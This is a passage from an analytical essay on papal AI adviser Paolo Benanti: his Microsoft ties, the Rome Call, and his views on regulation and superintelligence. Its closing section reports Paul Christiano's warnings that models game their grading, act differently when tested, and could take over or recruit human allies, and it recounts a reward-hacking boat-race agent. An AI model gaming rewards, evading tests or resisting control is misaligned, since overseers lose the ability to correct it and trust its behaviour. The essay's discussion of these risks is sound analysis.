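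Benanti also plays on his image as a friar. When Horowitz asked about his appointment to the Italian commission, he fiddled with the knots on his belt and said that "obedience to authority is one of the vows". He was joking, since a friar vows obedience to his religious superiors, not to a prime minister. Horowitz reported that Giorgia Meloni had been displeased with the previous chairman. The joke let Benanti avoid that subject.

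### How Microsoft came to know him

In 2017 Cardinal Gianfranco Ravasi, who then ran the Vatican's culture department, organised an event at the Italian embassy to the Holy See, where Benanti spoke on the ethics of AI. Microsoft officials in the audience were impressed and asked to stay in touch. The following year Benanti told Paglia that "something big is moving". Horowitz writes that soon afterwards Benanti's contacts at Microsoft asked him to help arrange a meeting between Pope Francis and Brad Smith.

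Francis received Smith on 13 February 2019 (McClenahan, 2024, *Papal adviser, head of Microsoft talk ethics and AI*). Benanti attended with the Vatican delegation and translated the technical terms. He told Horowitz that the pope didn't at first realise what Microsoft did, but liked it when Smith took from his pocket a highlighted copy of one of Francis's speeches about social media. Microsoft signed the Rome Call a year later.

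D'Emilio instead mentions that Benanti helped at a 2023 meeting between Francis and Smith. Both accounts can be right, since D'Emilio also mentions an earlier meeting between the two men. GeekWire reported that in January 2023, in the week of Smith's podcast with Benanti, Francis addressed the Rome Call's new religious signatories at a gathering that included Microsoft and IBM executives.

In January 2024 Benanti joined Meloni's meeting with Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, and on 23 July he appeared with Smith at the company's campus in Redmond, near Seattle.

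### The charge of moral cover

At Redmond, Smith acknowledged that people had questioned Microsoft's relationship with the Church. He said some disagreed with Catholic teaching and others thought a tie to one religion was too narrow, and he answered that the Church and Microsoft both have universal missions. His answer doesn't address the more damaging complaint that a company can gain moral credit this way while giving up very little.

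The Italian philosopher Daniela Tafani makes that complaint about the whole field. In *What’s wrong with “AI ethics” narratives*, Tafani (2022) argues that technology companies promote AI ethics much as tobacco companies funded research, to protect their reputations and hold off regulation. She also attacks the idea that engineers can choose moral values and translate them into computational terms, which is very close to what Benanti proposed in 2018.

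John Slattery, who directs a technology ethics centre at Duquesne University, called the Rome Call "well-intentioned but toothless" in Commonweal, an American Catholic magazine. He cited leaked Facebook documents as evidence that a company doesn't necessarily put its public promise to be responsible before its shareholders' interests. The technology writer Marco Fioretti, in Zona-M's *Vatican calls for ethics* (2020), welcomed the Call but asked why its launch included Microsoft and IBM and none of the weak and underprivileged people it promised to protect.

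Jay Richards, a Catholic fellow at the Discovery Institute, was worried instead by the Call's appeal for "new forms of regulation". In Mind Matters' *Why Does the Vatican Need Microsoft?* (2020), he suspected that large companies wanted rules that would keep out smaller competitors, and he called the project "an ecclesiastical version of regulatory capture". This criticism is less plausible than the one about moral cover, because a non-binding text gives no regulator any power to capture, while a company only has to sign to get moral cover.

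Benanti told Horowitz that he receives no payment from Microsoft. There is no evidence against this, but these critics didn't accuse him of taking bribes. A company can benefit from a friar's reputation without paying him, and he gets an audience and access to the people who run it.

His case for engagement is better. He sees the Rome Call as a way to get companies, governments and religions to agree on principles and then follow them. In a 2025 interview with AEI, he said the aim from the beginning was a non-denominational text that could be "minimally acceptable to everyone". That explains why so many different organisations signed it and why Slattery found it toothless, since a text that everyone can accept is unlikely to forbid anything a signatory badly wants to do. Benanti doesn't trust the industry to regulate itself, so he can't regard the Call as a substitute for law, and the Call's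 own request for regulation supports this view.

His writing about Microsoft is a better test of his independence than the question of payment. In January 2026 the company promised that its data centres would not raise residents' electricity bills and would return more water than they used. In *Se i giganti tecnologici sono costretti a scendere dall’iperuranio digitale*, a column for Il Sole 24 Ore, Benanti (2026) praised the promise as political realism but warned that public control over water and power erodes when access depends on a corporation's goodwill. He asked whether Microsoft's AI courses in schools would train informed citizens or future operators of its products, and whether a rural town could really refuse a company worth trillions. He wrote that the arrangement could become a "golden cage". A company's mouthpiece wouldn't write this, although he named Smith as the man behind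 the plan without mentioning their long acquaintance.

The same dispute returned in May 2026, when Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch of *Magnifica Humanitas*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported criticism that the Vatican was tacitly giving the company its "seal of approval", and some critics called this "pope washing". Tristan Harris, a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, told reporters the unease was a "valid concern", but he also praised Anthropic for doing things its competitors don't.

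The encyclical partly supports Benanti's side, because Leo attacked the concentration of power and data in a few private companies despite Olah's presence. But in a passage Fortune (2026) quoted, Leo also wrote that "it is not enough to invoke ethics in the abstract" and called for robust laws and independent oversight, neither of which the Rome Call provides.

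## The interviews of 2025 and 2026

### Safety belts and slow laws

In an interview published in February 2025, but probably given in 2024, Heuer asked Benanti what binding rules for AI should look like. Benanti compared guardrails for AI to a safety belt. He said rules of the road exist to avoid accidents and don't constrain how cars evolve. In his view, AI needs similar rules wherever machines replace people, such as in medicine, so that the speed of innovation doesn't damage human dignity, "the most fragile part of us".

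The safety belt comparison doesn't quite fit Benanti's view that regulation shouldn't limit development. Manufacturers sold cars for more than half a century before the American government required belts in new ones in 1968, and that rule constrained how they built cars. The comparison therefore supports rules that bind developers.

He also warned against rushing to make rules before anyone understands the technology. His good example was the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. Because legislators worked slowly, he argued, they wrote broad criteria instead of a fixed list of protected data, so the law also covers whatever AI later manages to link to a person. This is a good argument for broad criteria but a poor one for delay, because the broad definition didn't come from working slowly. The EU's 1995 data protection directive already covered any information about an identifiable person, when few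 Europeans had used the internet.

When Heuer asked about existential risks, Benanti talked about language. He said AI mixes all human knowledge into answers that people have to take on trust, which could change how one generation passes on its understanding of the world to the next. Asked about a future "super AI", he predicted that people would treat it as a god, and joked that it wouldn't be the first time the Church had "competitors in the market". He dismissed machine consciousness by arguing that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve only certain problems. That limit doesn't show much about consciousness, because it applies to the questions a program can answer, and being conscious isn't answering a question. A machine could also be dangerous without being conscious.

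In July 2025 he made a more specific proposal to Shane Tews of AEI, asking whether people need a "cognitive right" to know when a machine tends to influence them. He reasoned that the core of human dignity is the ability to choose one's own course in life, and that systems which predict behaviour also change it, as when a streaming service suggests the next film. With such a right, a diabetic could accept a system that prompts her to take her insulin, much as people accept a smartwatch that reminds them to exercise. He was more worried about machines that influence where people live or work.

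This partly fills a gap in his Notre Dame lecture, where he didn't explain how to tell good steering from bad. He now distinguishes them by whether the person knows about the steering and agrees to it. But most people click through cookie banners without reading them, and a teenager who knows that an app is designed to keep her scrolling may do so anyway.

Benanti also discussed Leo's statements on AI, and the documents published under Francis, with the technology critic Paris Marx on the podcast episode Tech Won't Save Us' *Will the Pope Be An Ally Against AI?*

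### The call to prohibit superintelligence

Benanti told Tews that the issue was "not a matter of allowing or preventing some kind of technology", but two months later he helped write an appeal to prevent one. *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (LeggeZero, 2025) gives a participant's account of the drafting in the Vatican on 11 September. Benanti sat at the table with the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, while Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, followed online. They argued over the meaning of "superintelligence" and even over commas.

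In the finished text, *Fraternity in the age of AI*, the group told Pope Leo and other leaders that building uncontrollable systems is "morally unacceptable and must be legally prohibited". They opposed developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and the public had clearly consented. They also asked for a binding treaty and an oversight body with power to enforce it.

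Helping to draft a joint text doesn't prove that Benanti believes every line of it. But in October 2025 he also signed a public statement from the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The statement sets nearly the same two conditions. He then made the argument under his own name in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, which follows the September appeal closely, in places almost phrase for phrase. He wrote that AI must never make lethal decisions, in war or anywhere else, and that developers can't hide behind the "black box" complexity of what they build.

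In Compact's *How the Pope Can Fight AI Disaster*, William Jones of the Future of Life Institute interpreted Benanti's view as "we must not proceed in building superintelligence." That is a little stronger than what Benanti wrote, since he named conditions under which development could go ahead.

The essay also relies on the religious claim that human intelligence has a "divine spark" which computation lacks. Even if this is true, we can't infer from it what machines will be able to do. A system with no soul might still plan better than the people trying to stop it. An atheist can fully accept the case for his two conditions, because it depends on whether anyone can control such a system.

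### Coffee beans and emergency rooms

The Catholic magazine Omnes interviewed him in January 2026 about his book *The Collapse of Babel*, in which he argues that algorithms deepen polarization by reinforcing people's existing ideas and discarding others. As a result, people talk less and know less about what others think. But he told the magazine that the real problem with AI is complexity.

His best example was a coffee factory, which he had also described to Tews. A deep learning system picks out mouldy beans, and nobody can explain its individual choices. This hardly matters, because at worst the factory throws away some good beans. A hospital could use the same kind of algorithm to decide which emergency patient to treat first, and there the lack of an explanation matters a great deal. Benanti concluded that the problem is where society uses the algorithm.

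In practice, this lets a regulator check what harm a mistake would do and who would suffer it. The reasoning in the EU's AI Act is similar, and the Act lists emergency triage as a high-risk use. This approach works less well for a general-purpose chatbot, which may be used in both the factory and the hospital. Its developer can't know every setting in advance, so some of the rules have to apply before anyone puts the system to use.

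Benanti then imagined a self-driving car that learns from the traffic in Madrid. It learns to stop at red lights, as everyone wants. But drivers see children later than adults and brake later for them, so the car might learn to brake less for children. Nobody intended this, and Benanti asked whether the owner, the producer or the software engineer is responsible. He found the question very complex. Tracing the cause may be complex, but deciding who pays is easier because European law has made producers liable for defective products without proof of fault since the 1980s.

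On jobs, he cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that abstract reasoning is easier for machines than simple physical tasks. A calculator costs one euro, he said, while a robotic hand that can stir coffee costs at least 150,000. He inferred that the best-paid jobs would go first. But the tasks that are easiest for machines aren't always the best paid. The paradox suggests that call-centre staff, who work with words, are easier to replace than surgeons, who work with their hands and earn far more.

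The magazine also asked about the moratorium on AI that some scientists had once wanted. Benanti said it was impossible because too much money was at stake and China and the United States could not trust each other. Yet three months earlier he had signed a call for a prohibition on superintelligence, which would need the same trust. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes Russell, another signatory, as saying that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. This distinction is weaker than it seems, because a safety requirement that nobody can yet meet has the effect of a ban until somebody meets it.

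Benanti probably thinks a prohibition would be right but doesn't expect governments to agree on one. He had told Heuer something similar about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, saying that whether it works is debatable but "something is better than nothing".

### His reading of *Magnifica Humanitas*

Leo's encyclical led to a new round of interviews with Benanti. He discussed it on Italian radio two days after its release (Almaviva's *We're not data* (2026)). In the summer he talked to the American journalist Kara Swisher, whose podcast On with Kara Swisher described him as seeing the AI race as a question of power, democracy, belief and human dignity. They also discussed Peter Thiel's views on the Antichrist and whether the Church could help countries agree on shared safeguards.

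His fullest commentary is in Decode39's *The AI encyclical is a compass for the unknown*. Benanti compared Leo XIV with Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) addressed the condition of industrial workers. He said Leo XIII was not criticising steam engines: "The issue was power, not technology." Today, he argued, a few private companies are gathering computing power without having to answer to any democratic body.

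Benanti drew practical demands from older Catholic principles. The Church teaches that the goods of the earth are meant for everyone, and for Benanti this means that data and platforms can't belong exclusively to a few companies. He takes subsidiarity, the principle that decisions should be made as close as possible to the people they affect, to require real democratic control over algorithms that shape a community's life. A legislator couldn't tell from either demand what to do next. Leo XIII was more specific in *Rerum Novarum*, where he defended workers' associations and a living wage.

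Benanti told Decode39 that, as scientific director of the RenAIssance Foundation, he had the honour of contributing to the "journey" that led to the encyclical. He didn't claim to have drafted any of it, and no published account of its preparation credits him with helping to write it. A member of the panel that presented the encyclical, writing in Durham University's *The story of Pope Leo's landmark text on AI technology* (2026), traced its background to the Minerva Dialogues with technology leaders.

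In June he made the argument to scientists in an article for Nature, which the Catholic news site Zeale summarized. He described the encyclical as "a diagnosis of who governs AI and on whose behalf". He criticized the American reliance on self-regulation as "more an abdication of responsibility than governance", and said that scientists who claim to be neutral are complicit. He also compared the encyclical to earlier popes' encyclicals responding to Nazism and Stalinism. That comparison is overblown, since those popes were writing about governments that were imprisoning and killing people.

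Benanti wrote that the power to decide how AI systems reason, and "whose values they embed", is a political issue. In 2018 he had mostly asked how to get moral values into a machine. Asking whose values they are is an improvement because it doesn't require finding a universal language first.

In *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström found a serious omission in the encyclical. Leo doesn't discuss the risk that a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals could wipe out humanity, and Häggström called this "bizarre" in such a wide-ranging document. Benanti had signed a statement prompted partly by that risk, but he didn't mention the omission to Decode39. He praised Leo for describing the present instead of making a "futuristic prediction".

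### Who controls the phone

In a September 2026 interview with *Welt am Sonntag*, which Kathpress reported in German, Benanti used the example of a phone to explain the concentration of power. He said the buyer has probably paid 1,000 to 1,500 euros for the phone and owns the hardware, but has only a licence for the software. Because the company still owns the software, he said, it can make the buyer use the phone the way it wants, and the buyer has "absolutely no influence" over that.

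In one real case of this, Apple admitted in 2017 that its software updates had slowed down older iPhones with worn batteries, even though their owners had paid for them in full. But the licence matters less than Benanti suggested. Some licences let users change and share the software freely, and a company could lock a phone even if the buyer owned every line of code. The maker has control because it can change the software remotely and stop the owner from doing the same. "Absolutely no influence" is also too strong, because an EU law forced Apple to allow rival app stores on European iPhones in 2024.

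In June 2024 Justin McLellan of Catholic News Service reported a talk at the Vatican in which Benanti had already made the same point about Tesla cars. Once people digitize a process, he argued, it moves into the cloud, and "who will own the cloud will own the processes". A tax office that runs its checks on a rented AI system would then be in the phone buyer's position. An elected government sets the policy, but the supplier can change what the system does or withdraw it. Benanti told *Welt am Sonntag* that power is shifting within the existing order and that this shift completely overwhelms democratic institutions.

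Extending the point from phones to governments is reasonable, but a government has far more options than a phone buyer. It can write the contract, run a downloadable model on its own computers, or pass a law, whereas the buyer can only accept the terms or return the phone.

Kathpress wrote in a subheading that Benanti sees the greatest danger in the regulation of the new technology, but his quoted words don't support this. He said that the technology isn't the problem, "but how we regulate it", and in context he was complaining that the rules are inadequate. The agency's main headline, about limiting the power of new technologies, is much closer to what he meant.

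### From "why" to "how much"

Benanti also told *Welt am Sonntag* that his question about AI was "How much is too much?" He had rejected that question in January 2023, when he explained on Tools and Weapons how he came to work with Microsoft and the Vatican. He said then that he questioned technology without wanting to "control and limit it", and that he asked "not how much is too much, but why?"

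The German wording alone would be weak evidence of a change, because it passed from the newspaper through a second news agency before Kathpress printed it. But Biondi, in *Ai, train the man or productivity will not increase*, quotes Benanti using the same phrase earlier, when he asked "how much is too much?" at the Trento economics festival. He explained there that nobody needs to debate whether AI is good or bad, as people once did with Galileo's telescope, and that the Industrial Revolution was a better comparison. He very probably chose the phrase himself, since it appears in both Italian and German reports.

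The setting explains part of the contrast. In 2023 Benanti was talking to the president of Microsoft, who would naturally prefer questions about "why" to calls for limits. Benanti was also concerned with limits well before 2026. At the Vatican in June 2024, he called on society to set ethical limits for AI.

Still, his view changed on one point. In 2023 he didn't want to limit technology, and in January 2024 he told the Associated Press that regulation shouldn't limit its development. By the end of 2025 he had twice signed in support of prohibiting the development of a particular kind of AI. Those signatures are better evidence of the change than anything he said in an interview.

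### People or machines

Benanti told *Welt am Sonntag* that natural stupidity frightened him, not artificial intelligence. "It is the people who control it that I fear," he said. Two months later, Paul Christiano described the opposite danger, that nobody will control AI, in a lecture series that Hinton hosts in Toronto. Christiano used to lead OpenAI's research on making AI systems do what people intend and now sits on the board of its foundation.

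He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quoted him as meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reported that he was worried because training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and they are learning to game the grading. Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence is closer than people expected and that nobody knows how to keep it under control.

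In a well-known case from 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game. They rewarded it for points, expecting it to learn to finish the race. Instead, the agent scored more by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while its boat caught fire and crashed into others. The researchers could stop the game, but Christiano worried about systems that people can't stop.

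Benanti can reasonably reply that people chose the reward that led the boat astray, and people could correct it. If an AI system ever escapes control, it will be because a company built it and a government allowed the company to do so, so rules for the people in charge of both are the right remedy for both dangers. His essay on superintelligence supports this reading, because in it he assigned responsibility to developers, corporations and governments.

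The reply answers the question of who is to blame, but it doesn't show that fear of the machines is misplaced, because careful and well-meaning people could also lose control of a system they can't test properly. Christiano said that models already notice when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He also expected an AI resisting control to recruit human allies and play people off against each other. Ordinary people might then be unable to tell whether the AI was causing the trouble or a government or company was abusing it, so telling them to fear the people and not the AI would be bad advice.

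Benanti's written position is better than his remark about fear. He asked for scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built "safely and controllably", which makes sense only if the technology could escape the control of the people in charge of it. But he hasn't explained how the rules could arrive in time. The privacy law whose slowness he praised to Heuer took more than six years from the first proposal in 2012 until it applied in 2018, about twice as long as Christiano thinks we may have.
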